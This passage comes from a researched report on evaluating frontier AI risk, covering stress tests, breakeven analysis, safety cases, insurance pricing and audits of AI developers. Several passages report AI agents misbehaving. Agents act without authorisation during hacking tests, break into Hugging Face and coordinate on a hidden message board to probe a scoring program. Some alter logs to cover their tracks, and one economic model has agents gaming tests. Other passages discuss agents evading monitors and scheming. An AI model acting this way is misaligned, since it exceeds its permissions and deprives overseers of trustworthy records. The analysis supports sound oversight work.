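| Supply-chain attack in a simulation | GPT-6 Astra | Not in press report | 29.2% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Not in press report | 6.3% |
| | GPT-5.5 | Not in press report | 0 |
| Takeover of a hardened simulated network | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 | 12 |
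| | GPT-6 Astra | 11 completed | 11 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Not in press report | 0 |

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. A recession scenario can remain useful for years, but Zero Energy could no longer distinguish between the strongest models by the time AISI published the results.

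OpenAI had tried a different kind of adverse scenario in 2025, before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models. Anyone can retrain an open model, so the worst case is an attacker who does this skilfully. Eric Wallace and colleagues simulated such an attack in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and gave it tools such as a web browser for the biology tasks. The retrained model did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" danger level. It was at most slightly better at biology than existing open models. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

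This study was closer to a bank stress test than AISI's trials were, because it had a pass mark and a decision depended on the result. But OpenAI wrote the scenario, ran the test, set the pass mark and wanted to release the model. OpenAI also could not test training methods that nobody had invented yet, and it can't recall the weights if a better method appears.

British politicians have asked for another kind of AI stress test. Claims Journal's *UK Lawmakers Call for AI Stress Tests on Banks as Risks Mount* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised regulators for waiting to see what happens when more than three quarters of British financial firms already use AI. The committee suggested that the tests start with market shocks caused by AI. According to QA Financial's *BoE moves to test AI risks*, the Bank of England replied that it is running scenario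 analysis and simulations of AI agents in financial markets. The Bank is especially interested in whether many agents might buy or sell at the same time and so amplify a crash. These simulations test the financial system's exposure to AI, not whether a particular model would help somebody build a weapon.

### What AI trials still lack

A bank's stress-test result is a single ratio, because every loss is counted in money. AISI's results are rates of behaviour, and there is no agreed way to convert them into a common unit of loss. Putting a loss into money can be difficult even in banking. Grünbichler (2026), in *The ECB's geopolitical stress test needs a price*, argues that only a market could establish what insurance against a geopolitical loss should cost, and that no such market exists.

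Estimating annual losses from a rate of behaviour requires several other numbers. Suppose a developer's agents carry out ten million tasks a year, and one in 100,000 puts a model in a situation like AISI's simulation. That would be 100 tasks a year. At GPT-6 Astra's rate of 29.2 per cent, the model would carry out about 29 attacks. If safeguards and human reviewers stopped 19 out of 20, about 1.5 would succeed, and at $2 million each they would cost about $3 million a year. Of these numbers, AISI measured only the 29.2 per cent. If the situation arose in one task in 1,000, the annual loss would be about $300 million.

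Many harms would be better measured in their own units than in money. Evaluators could count deaths, stolen records and hours without an essential service separately, and set a limit for each. This avoids putting a price on a life, but a model could stay just below every limit and still do a great deal of harm in total.

A harder problem is that AI has no equivalent of a bank's capital buffer. Capital absorbs a loss whatever its cause, even one that no scenario included. AI safeguards are designed for specific risks, so a filter for questions about pathogens won't stop an agent from breaking into a server. Insurance can cover a wider range of harms, but it pays victims afterwards and doesn't prevent the harm.

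Evaluators could run each scenario with the safeguards on and off to measure how much protection they provide. If a model completed an attack in 29 per cent of runs without them and 1 per cent with them, the difference would show how much the developer relies on them. The comparison wouldn't hold for a skilled attacker who had found a way around the safeguards, so evaluators would need to test that case separately.

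The time available to respond is another kind of buffer. In the July incident, the agents' unauthorised activity began on 25 July and AISI's security team noticed it on 28 July. AISI then contained it within about an hour. A regulator that staged harmless incidents to see how many a developer notices could also measure how long the developer takes to notice and contain them. It would look for harms that could become irreversible faster than the developer can find and stop them.

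In setting a pass mark, the ECB could base its three points of capital on several past crises, but AI has no comparable record. OpenAI used existing models as its standard, which is practical but could allow danger to accumulate. If regulators accept each new model that is up to 10 per cent more dangerous than the last, the tenth could be about 2.6 times as dangerous as the model they started with. A fixed limit avoids this, but somebody has to justify where it is set.

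AI trials do have one advantage over bank stress tests, which is that AISI can watch the AI model act. A bank supervisor never sees a bank go through the recession in the scenario and has to rely on a model such as the one that failed at Fannie Mae. But an AI trial can itself do harm, as the July incident nearly did, while a bank stress test is a calculation that puts no deposits at risk. AISI has since promised tighter control of internet access and monitoring that can block an agent during a test.

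Finally, a bank that fails a stress test must raise capital or stop paying dividends. After the Zero Energy results, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to revisit their own risk assessments. This was sensible, but it left the work to the potential victims. Judge's account of 2009 suggests that evaluators need a remedy ready before they publish bad results. An AI developer could agree in advance to limit access to a model if it exceeds a stated rate in a stated scenario, and keep an older, better-tested model available for customers who depend on the service to switch to.

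## Breakeven analysis when the risk is unknown

Nobody can yet say how often a frontier model will cause a serious accident, but firms and regulators still have to decide whether to use it. Breakeven analysis, like a reverse stress test, works backwards from an outcome. It finds the value of an unknown quantity at which a decision's costs equal its benefits. The analyst then asks whether the true value is likely to be higher or lower, which may be easier than estimating it.

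### How American regulators use it

American agencies generally have to show that the benefits of a major rule justify its costs. In *The Limits of Quantification* (2014), Cass Sunstein recommends breakeven analysis for rules whose benefits an agency can't measure. Sunstein is a law professor who, from 2009 to 2012, ran the White House office that reviews major rules.

One of his examples is a 2014 rule that requires rear-view cameras in new vehicles. The Department of Transportation expected it to cost $546 million to $620 million, perhaps as much as $924 million. It valued the benefits it could measure at $265 million to $396 million, or at most $595 million. The Department went ahead because of benefits it couldn't measure. Many of the people hit by reversing vehicles are small children, some of them run over by their own parents, and a camera also makes parking easier.

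Sunstein points out that the Department did no formal breakeven analysis, but a rough one is easy. At the top of both main ranges, the costs exceed the measured benefits by $224 million. If these are annual figures and Americans buy 16 million new vehicles a year, the unmeasured benefits need to be worth about $14 per vehicle to break even, which many drivers would probably pay for easier parking alone.

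The Department of Justice finished a breakeven calculation for rules on wheelchair access to toilets. For one type of room, the costs exceeded the measured benefits by $32.6 million a year, and disabled people would use the rooms 677 million times a year. The rule would therefore break even if they valued the extra safety, independence and dignity at just under 5 cents per use. For another type, they would have to value these benefits at $2.20 per use, and it is harder to be sure that they do.

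The method works best when the analyst can put a bound on the unknown value. A rule that costs $200 million is worthwhile if its benefits are at least $200 million and not worthwhile if they are at most $100 million, even if nobody knows the exact figure. If a financial crisis costs $1 trillion, a $5 billion rule has to reduce the chance of one by at least half a percentage point to break even.

If there are no obvious bounds, Sunstein suggests looking at similar things that already have a price. American agencies value a "statistical life" at about $9 million, because people will pay about $90 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. He thinks this figure could be an upper limit for many lesser harms. If that doesn't help either, the agency can at least state what would have to be true for the rule to be worthwhile.

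### The breakeven failure rate of an AI agent

Suppose a firm wants to use an AI agent for *N* = 1 million tasks a year. The agent would save it *B* = $4 million a year after ordinary costs, but a serious failure would cost it *L* = $50 million. If each task has a probability *p* of causing such a failure, the expected loss is *N* × *p* × *L* a year. This equals the benefit when

*p* = *B* / (*N* × *L*) = 4 million / (1 million × 50 million) = 8 in 100 million.

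At that rate the firm would have a serious failure about once every 12.5 years. An agent exactly at breakeven has a 67 per cent chance of getting through five years without one, so a good record means little at first. By the rule of three, the firm would need about 37.5 million trials without a failure, or more than 37 years of the agent's normal work, to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below breakeven.

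| Change to the example | Breakeven failure rate per task | Trials without failure needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 in 100 million | 37.5 million |
| The benefit is $2 million a year | 4 in 100 million | 75 million |
| Tasks and benefit both double | 8 in 100 million | 37.5 million |
| A failure costs $500 million | 8 in 1 billion | 375 million |
| Safeguards stop nine failures in ten before they do harm | 8 in 10 million | 3.75 million |
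| Employees would cause the same failure once in 5 million tasks | 28 in 100 million | 10.7 million |
| A failure does $5 billion of harm to others, counted in place of *L* | 8 in 10 billion | 3.75 billion |

The breakeven rate is the benefit per task ($4) divided by the loss per failure, so the size of the operation doesn't affect it if the benefit grows with that size. The comparison with employees matters more than people may expect, because if employees would sometimes make the same mistake, the agent only has to avoid being much worse than they are.

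The firm can greatly reduce the testing it needs by measuring the agent and its safeguards separately. Suppose it shows that the agent attempts something disastrous in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks, and that the safeguards miss fewer than 1 in 1,250 such attempts. Multiplying these gives a rate of uncaught attempts below 8 in 100 million tasks. Showing the first takes about 30,000 trials with no disastrous attempt, and showing the second takes about 3,750 staged attempts, all of them caught. But the multiplication works only if the safeguards are as good at catching real attempts as staged ones, so the result would be worthless if the agent had learned to avoid the monitoring.

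### The firm's breakeven and society's

The last row of the table is roughly society's breakeven. Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 100 million. The firm gains $4 million a year from the agent and has an expected loss of $500,000 a year from failures, so it will use the agent, even though the expected loss to other people is $50 million a year. At any failure rate between 8 in 10 billion and 8 in 100 million, the agent benefits the firm but is a net loss for society as a whole.

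Society's calculation should include all the benefits. If the firm's customers gained another $16 million a year, society's breakeven would rise to 4 in a billion, still a twentieth of the firm's. Making the firm pay for the harm would close the gap only if the firm had $5 billion. A firm with $200 million can't lose more than that, so its breakeven would be 2 in 100 million however much harm it did.

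Competition might restrain AI agents even without such liability, because an agent that wastes resources costs its owner money. Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, examines this idea with a mathematical model in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026).

Each firm in the model gives an AI agent some computing capacity. The agent puts an amount *a* into useful work and diverts the rest, *b*, to an unauthorised task, such as passing a test of its software without solving the real problem. It values both the firm's expected profit and the score it gets from the unauthorised task. It therefore diverts capacity until

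*m* × (profit from one more unit of useful work) = *ψ* / (*b*<sub>0</sub> + *b*).

The right-hand side is what one more diverted unit adds to the score, which shrinks as the agent diverts more. The constants *ψ* and *b*<sub>0</sub> describe how much the agent cares about the score. The share of profit the firm can expect to keep, *m*, is below 1 because an accident might hit every firm at once.

If agents everywhere divert more capacity, firms produce less and need fewer workers, so wages fall. Cheap labour and scarce AI make the remaining useful work more profitable, which discourages further diversion. Pinter calls this price discipline. But diversion also makes the common accident more likely. The accident would destroy profits without affecting the agents' scores, so the higher risk makes useful work less attractive to them.

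Which effect is stronger depends on how much capacity the agents already divert. In one of Pinter's examples, the same economy can settle with agents diverting about 3, 35 or 87 per cent of capacity. Misbehaving is worth it if all the agents expect an accident, but not if each expects the others to behave.

Firms in the basic model also buy too much AI. Each firm ignores that its own purchase slightly raises wages, which weakens the discipline on other firms' agents, and slightly raises everyone's risk. In Pinter's illustration, firms install 1 unit of capacity, while human welfare would be highest at about 0.86.

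The result can reverse when there are two industries, such as one that makes software and another that makes devices that need it. More AI in the device industry makes software relatively scarce and expensive, so the software agents may return to useful work. Total diversion can then fall, and firms may be buying too little AI for devices. A tax on all AI capacity could therefore do harm in one industry and good in the other.

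Pinter's model assumes that agents care about profit. An agent that cared only about its score would ignore prices. Pinter also asked frontier AI models for plausible parameter values, and their central answers implied little diversion. This is weak evidence, and he calls the exercise exploratory. His model is more useful as a warning about the worked example, which treats the failure rate as fixed. If every firm compares today's failure rate with its own breakeven and decides to go ahead, that rate may change.

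### Objections to relying on a breakeven value

Daniel Farber (2014), in *Breaking Bad?*, replied to Sunstein that an agency uses breakeven analysis because it can't estimate some quantity, so it may be no better at finding that quantity's bounds. Officials who mostly agree with one another and have seen years pass without an accident may rule out the worst cases too quickly. Farber cites the failures to foresee that terrorists would use airliners as weapons and that a tsunami could cause a nuclear meltdown.

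Small chances of a very bad outcome can also change the decision. Suppose the firm in the example is 90 per cent sure that its agent's failure rate is 1 in 100 million, but thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it is 1 in a million. The rate is then probably well below the breakeven of 8 in 100 million. But the average is

0.9 × 10<sup>−8</sup> + 0.1 × 10<sup>−6</sup> = 10.9 in 100 million,

so the firm should expect to lose money. An analyst can avoid the mistake by comparing the breakeven with this average instead of the most likely rate. Farber's objection still has some force, however, because the average requires probabilities, and the attraction of breakeven analysis was that it seemed to do without them.

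Farber also doubts that a value from one case can be used in another. Sunstein thought it would be hard to defend valuing a sea otter above a human life, but the $9 million figure for a life reflects the extra pay that workers want for slightly riskier jobs, which doesn't apply to otters. The value of protecting otters depends on tourism, ecology and what people would give up to prevent their suffering. Farber's point also applies to a leak of medical records by an AI agent, since the value people place on avoiding a small risk of death is a poor guide to the value they place on privacy.

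Finally, he worries that the method encourages yes-or-no decisions. The Department of Justice found that its rules against prison rape passed the test easily, then refused requests to make them stricter. An AI agent can also pass when a safer version would be better. If the agent in the example fails 6 times in 100 million tasks, its expected failures cost $3 million a year and leave a net gain of $1 million. A $1 million filter that prevented half the failures would raise the net gain to $1.5 million.

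Farber prefers other methods for some hard cases, including surveys of experts and detailed scenarios. Another option is to take a weighted average of the best and worst outcomes. Suppose the firm knows only that its agent's failure rate is between 1 in 10 billion and 1 in 100,000. It gains almost $4 million a year at the low end and loses $496 million at the high end, so it should refuse to use the agent if it gives the worst case a weight of more than about 0.8 per cent. This rule is clearer than saying that the breakeven rate falls within the range, but someone still has to choose the weight.

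A range that wide may be a reason to change the agent's job, since engineers can often limit what an agent can access much sooner than evaluators can learn how it behaves. If the firm restricts the agent's permissions so that no failure can cost more than $500,000, the breakeven rises to 8 in a million, and 375,000 clean trials are enough.

Economists speak of Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, when people can list the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) says breakeven analysis still works if the uncertainty is bounded. If some use of AI would cost $500 million and bring benefits of between $600 million and $500 billion, a ban would be a bad idea because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. But sometimes there are no useful bounds. If a technology brings $900 million of benefits and an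 unknown chance of various exceptionally serious harms, he accepts that the method can't settle the matter. Treating every outcome as equally likely doesn't help, because there is no more reason to assume equal probabilities than any others.

One alternative is the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher John Rawls thought it made sense when nobody can assign probabilities, when people care little about gains above a safe minimum, and when the other options could have unacceptable outcomes. A profitable firm comes close to meeting these conditions if using an AI agent could save it a little on invoices but might ruin it. The condition about gains is doubtful for frontier AI as a whole, since many people hope it will bring cures and great wealth. Sunstein adds that avoiding the worst case can be very expensive, prevent "miracles" or create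 new uncertain risks.

Very large losses also make the answer less useful. If a failure would cost $1 trillion, the agent in the example breaks even at 4 failures in a trillion tasks, a rate that no realistic test could establish. The same arithmetic makes almost any precaution look worthwhile. Sunstein's earlier article describes a $900 million airport-scanner rule that passes breakeven analysis because one terrorist attack could cost far more. An agency could justify many rival precautions this way, so it also needs to ask how much risk each removes per dollar.

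If the harm can't be undone, a firm can't rely on trying the agent and stopping after the first failure. It may do better to wait and collect more evidence. Delaying for a year costs the firm in the example $4 million, so the delay is worthwhile if it has at least an 8 per cent chance of preventing a $50 million failure. For a $5 billion failure, the chance only has to be 0.08 per cent.

### The extinction risk that growth could justify

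In *The AI Dilemma*, the economist Chad Jones (2024) applies the same reasoning to human extinction, asking when society should continue with AI that makes people richer but might kill everyone. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people become richer, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion, *γ*. If consumption doubles, the value of an extra dollar falls by half when *γ* is 1 (log utility) and by three quarters when it is 2.

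Jones finds that with log utility, large gains in consumption can justify a 1 in 3 chance of extinction. A simple calculation gives the same figure. Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year, but brings a 1 per cent risk of extinction for each year that people use it. Extinction has a value of 0 and life at today's consumption a value of 6, measured so that a 1 per cent rise in today's consumption is worth 0.01. If society uses the AI for *T* years and then stops, keeping its gains, the expected value with log utility is

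e<sup>−0.01*T*</sup> × (6 + 0.1*T*).

The first factor is the chance of survival and the second is the value of life at the higher consumption. Each extra year adds 0.1 to the second factor but lowers the first by 1 per cent, so stopping is best when the second factor reaches 10, where a gain of 0.1 is also 1 per cent. That takes 40 years, and by then the chance of extinction is 1 − e<sup>−0.4</sup>, or 33 per cent.

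| Risk aversion (*γ*) | Best time to stop | Consumption by then, compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.6 times | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.3 times | 2.4% |

The answer changes so much because, with *γ* at 2, the value of life can never rise above 7, however rich people become. A rise from 6 to 7 can't justify a risk of more than 1 in 7. The answer also depends on the assumed growth rate. With log utility and 5 per cent growth instead of 10, society shouldn't use the AI at all.

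A LessWrong discussion, *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth*, notes that the acceptable risk also depends on how much AI would reduce ordinary deaths. This makes sense because extra years of life lose their value more slowly than extra possessions do. One commenter objects that the paper leaves out the real arguments against extinction and so "massively overvalues options that risk extinction". The calculation above does leave out people who would otherwise be born later, and counting them could greatly lower the acceptable risk.

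*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) instead estimates how much society should pay to remove the risk. Even at probabilities of around 1 per cent, the low end of AI experts' estimates, its ideal planner would give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year. These models show that two people who agree on the probability of extinction can still disagree about whether to continue, because they value wealth differently. The models can't be used to estimate the probability itself.

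### Fixed limits on risk

Engineers in safety-critical industries often set a maximum acceptable probability of harm and then try to show that a system stays below it. The argument and its supporting evidence are called a safety case. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) sketches such an argument for a fictional robot maker that wants an AI agent to write its code.

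The researchers claim in their safety case that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. They allow 1 in 20,000 for harm involving human malice and 1 in 20,000 for everything else, which they split equally between honest mistakes and scheming, in which the agent secretly pursues its own aims. If every possible harm belongs to exactly one category, the probabilities add up to the overall limit.

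This limit is much stricter than a financial breakeven. A 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $10 million costs $1,000 on average. If the agent saved the company $1 million over the three months, the breakeven chance of such a loss would be 10 per cent, a thousand times the limit. But the definition has no upper bound and includes accidents that kill people. A factory worker who gets none of the savings could reasonably object to a risk that rises with the company's profits.

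Unlike breakeven values, fixed limits don't become more lenient when a product is more profitable, and a regulator can apply the same one to every company. But somebody has to choose the number. Barrett and colleagues list the lack of a derivation for the 1 in 10,000 target among the unresolved problems with their safety case. A breakeven calculation could help by showing how much benefit would be lost under a proposed limit.

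A limit for one company may also be too weak for a whole industry. If 1,000 companies each ran an agent at the limit, and accidents were independent, the chance of at least one unacceptable accident would be about 10 per cent in three months and 33 per cent in a year.

Proving that a system meets the limit is as hard as proving that it is below breakeven. If the agent did 100,000 tasks in three months, the limit would allow one failure in a billion tasks, and showing that would take 3 billion trials without a failure. The safety case therefore relies on several layers of protection, including checks on the code and physical controls on the robots. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that a single cause might make several of these controls fail, which they consider a serious open problem. They claim only that the company could make the case if it built the controls and they worked, not that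 the agent is safe to use yet.

### Reading a probability from an insurance premium

An outsider who can't estimate a risk can look for somebody who has bet money on it. Suppose an insurer charges the firm in the worked example $300,000 a year to cover a $50 million loss, and expects to spend 60 per cent of its premiums on claims. The implied chance of a claim is

300,000 × 0.6 / 50 million = 0.36 per cent a year.

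Spread over a million tasks, that is 3.6 failures per billion tasks, far below the firm's breakeven. If the policy covered the whole loss, the firm could compare the $300,000 premium with its $4 million benefit without knowing the probability.

But most policies have a limit. If this one paid only the first $10 million of a loss, the same premium would imply a 1.8 per cent chance of a claim, so an outsider who didn't know about the limit would underestimate the risk by a factor of five. Exclusions also lead to underestimates. If the policy doesn't cover cyberattacks and they make up half the risk, the true chance of a serious failure is twice what the premium implies.

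Comparing the prices of policies with different limits can show how likely the insurer considers larger losses. If $10 million of cover costs $200,000 and $50 million costs $300,000, the insurer charges $100,000 for the extra $40 million. With the same allowance for expenses, this implies that the chance of the loss exceeding a given amount averages 0.15 per cent across amounts between $10 million and $50 million.

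The premium is no better a guide to the risk than the insurer's information. If 100 firms buy cover for three years and none makes a claim, the insurer has 300 policy-years of experience. By the rule of three, this shows only that the chance of a claim is below about 1 per cent a year. It shows even less if all the firms use the same model. A cautious insurer may then charge extra because it knows so little, while one that wants new customers may charge too little until the first large claim arrives. Sunstein (2024) mentions flood-insurance premiums as a possible signal of climate risk, but recalls that the economist John Maynard Keynes thought relying on current prices was "liable to collapse" when people know very little about the future.

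Some AI risks have no premium to interpret because, as Brundage and colleagues report, some insurers refuse to cover them. An insurer may refuse because it can't estimate the chance of an accident or fears thousands of claims at once, not necessarily because it thinks an accident is likely. Liability insurance also covers only the harm that a court could make the firm pay for, so even an accurate premium may reflect the firm's $50 million loss more than the $5 billion loss to everyone else.

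## Audits that use confidential information

An auditor uses records that the public can't see to check what an AI developer says about safety. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. The purpose is to find out whether the organisation's statements are accurate, whether it meets a standard, or both.

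A test measures something narrower than an audit does, such as how often a model gives harmful answers to a particular set of prompts. An auditor may run tests too, but also needs to know whether the company tested the right version, reported all the results and acted on them. A certifier checks a company against a fixed standard and issues a certificate if the company meets it. For example, Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025 under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The certificate shows that Anthropic has certain procedures for managing risk, but doesn't show that any particular Claude model is safe.

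### What an auditor can check without the weights

Test logs show how many versions of a model the developer tried and which tests it abandoned, so an auditor can tell whether a published score came from a single attempt or was the best of 27. Unpublished results show whether the developer left out unfavorable findings. The dates in incident files show whether the developer was slow to detect an incident or slow to disclose it. Release checklists and meeting notes show whether a worrying result delayed a launch. Interviews help the auditor learn whether staff follow the written procedures and decide which records to ask for next.

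Preparing records for an outside auditor can help a company find problems it might otherwise have missed, even before the auditor reads them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three break-ins, which it disclosed in July 2026. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic noticed a set that its search had missed, and found a fourth break-in there. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. This wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

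An auditor can assess everything they examine correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion about the company. Even thorough tests of a public chatbot provide little evidence about a stronger model that only staff use. Results go out of date when the developer relaxes a filter or gives the model a new tool. A model that refuses a dangerous request in one conversation may help when the request is split into harmless-looking parts across several conversations. A company may also protect its public service well but leave the model's weights easy to steal.

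Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assess the whole company, including its computing hardware. Training a large model takes a lot of computing power, so a developer would find it hard to hide a training run from an auditor who could account for all use of its chips.

The records may be unreliable if AI agents can alter them. OpenAI's agents tried to cover their tracks after breaking into companies in the summer of 2026, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In October METR recommended treating the tools that record AI behaviour as critical to security (*Updates*). An auditor should therefore ask whether the agents under investigation could have edited the logs.

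### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits. The costs are their own very uncertain estimates.

| Level | Time | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Limited | Weeks to a few months | Answers from several versions of one system, with filters on and off, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company says about itself | $300,000 to $600,000 |
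| 2: Moderate | Months | Grey-box access to key systems, samples of logs, incident and decision records, and staff from several departments | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
| 3: High | Several years | The weights of every model, the training data, and any record or employee the auditor asks for | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
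| 4: Very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware and unannounced inspections | That nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, an auditor might report that in three weeks of testing they found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, the auditor might say that they repeated the company's tests, got the same results and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. A level 2 audit would catch carelessness and cherry-picked results, but probably not a well-organised fraud. At level 3, the auditor could say that no large training run had gone undeclared. Level 4 is meant to convince even a rival government that suspects cheating.

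Level 1 still relies heavily on what the company says. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, for example, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" of questions. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that its test results weren't misleading. That is reasonable if OpenAI answered honestly, but METR couldn't verify that from the answers alone.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 1 achievable and expected level 2 to be achievable by mid-2026. They thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if companies and funders invested heavily soon. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

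The assurance level measures how sure the auditor can be of a conclusion, not how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible. The conclusion can also go out of date, because the company keeps changing its models. Brundage and colleagues want each report to state the conditions it depends on and to expire when any of them is no longer met. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they want the auditor to assume the worst about whatever it withheld, as financial auditors may do. The public can't safely assume the worst about every gap in a system card, but an auditor who asked for a specific file knows that the company chose not to provide it.

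### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has reviewed several of the reports in which Anthropic argues that its models pose little risk of catastrophe. Such a review is easier than a full audit because the developer writes the argument and the reviewer looks for faults in it. An auditor building an independent case might begin with dangers the developer never mentioned.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) considered whether two Claude models might secretly work against the people using them. Anthropic put the risk at "very low but not negligible", and METR agreed. METR saw drafts with and without the redactions, so it could judge whether the missing passages mattered. It could make the same comparison for a report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. METR (2026) published separate reviews of the February version and a revised one, so readers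 could see its views before Anthropic made changes. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the revised version mostly presented its evidence clearly but could have analysed some of it further.

METR was more critical in May 2026. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development, citing a survey of its own staff. METR (2026) objected that the survey was too small and its questions too crude to reveal much about the overall risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests.

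A later review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied on much less evidence. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its August report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. The power to veto still matters because the public might never have heard of a review that Anthropic blocked.

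METR had far more access for its November 2026 report on how quickly Anthropic's research was speeding up. It carried out the work from 12 August to 29 October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR saw data on training and computing power, test results for unreleased models, and interviews with staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its pace from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's own index of test scores gave 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

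Confidential data raised METR's figure above the 1.7 times that Anthropic had published in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, because METR included models that Anthropic hadn't released. In informal polls, staff also told METR that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, since people had given them quickly and one person's output isn't the whole company's.

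METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. This matters because Anthropic has promised extra security and monitoring by the time AI doubles the pace of its research progress, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. If the total pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level. That is just below the threshold, but the margins of error extend well to either side of it. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the study as her colleagues', thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

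METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that these models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already passed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. It also found that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports.

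Readers can't easily check any of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most useful, and METR admitted that the public had to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted this criticism in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might help other developers speed up too. Both reasons are plausible, but a company that wanted to hide an embarrassing detail could give the same ones. METR could at least say which of its conclusions depended on evidence readers couldn't see.

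### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research examine its internal records of the attack. METR published its findings on 26 August, 37 days after OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. METR described the investigation as brief.

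METR reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

Hugging Face could see that somebody had broken into its systems, but only OpenAI's records showed how the agents had coordinated. A black-box tester would have had to suspect that the agents might communicate and recreate the same conditions with hundreds of them. The finding about motives is less certain than the message counts, because an investigator has to infer an agent's purpose from what it wrote and did, and the written reasoning may be incomplete.

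The investigation also began with a known accident, so METR and Redwood had an obvious place to look. Their success doesn't show that auditors would have found the message board beforehand. METR has also done some work to find problems before an accident. In October it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and had found several new weaknesses.

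### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord at the White House agreeing to independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

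The hardest part of the negotiations was the right to publish. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what the evaluators could say. Anthropic then softened its position, and on 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company computers, desks and about the same access as its own risk assessors. Under the terms described in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can demand redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly dispute the redactions without revealing what they cover. The terms give METR no access to customers' data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models.

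Most evaluators get less access. Anthropic plans three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the section on chemical and biological weapons, is in that tier. A reader who knows only that an outside group reviewed a report therefore can't tell whether Anthropic could have stopped the group from publishing its findings.

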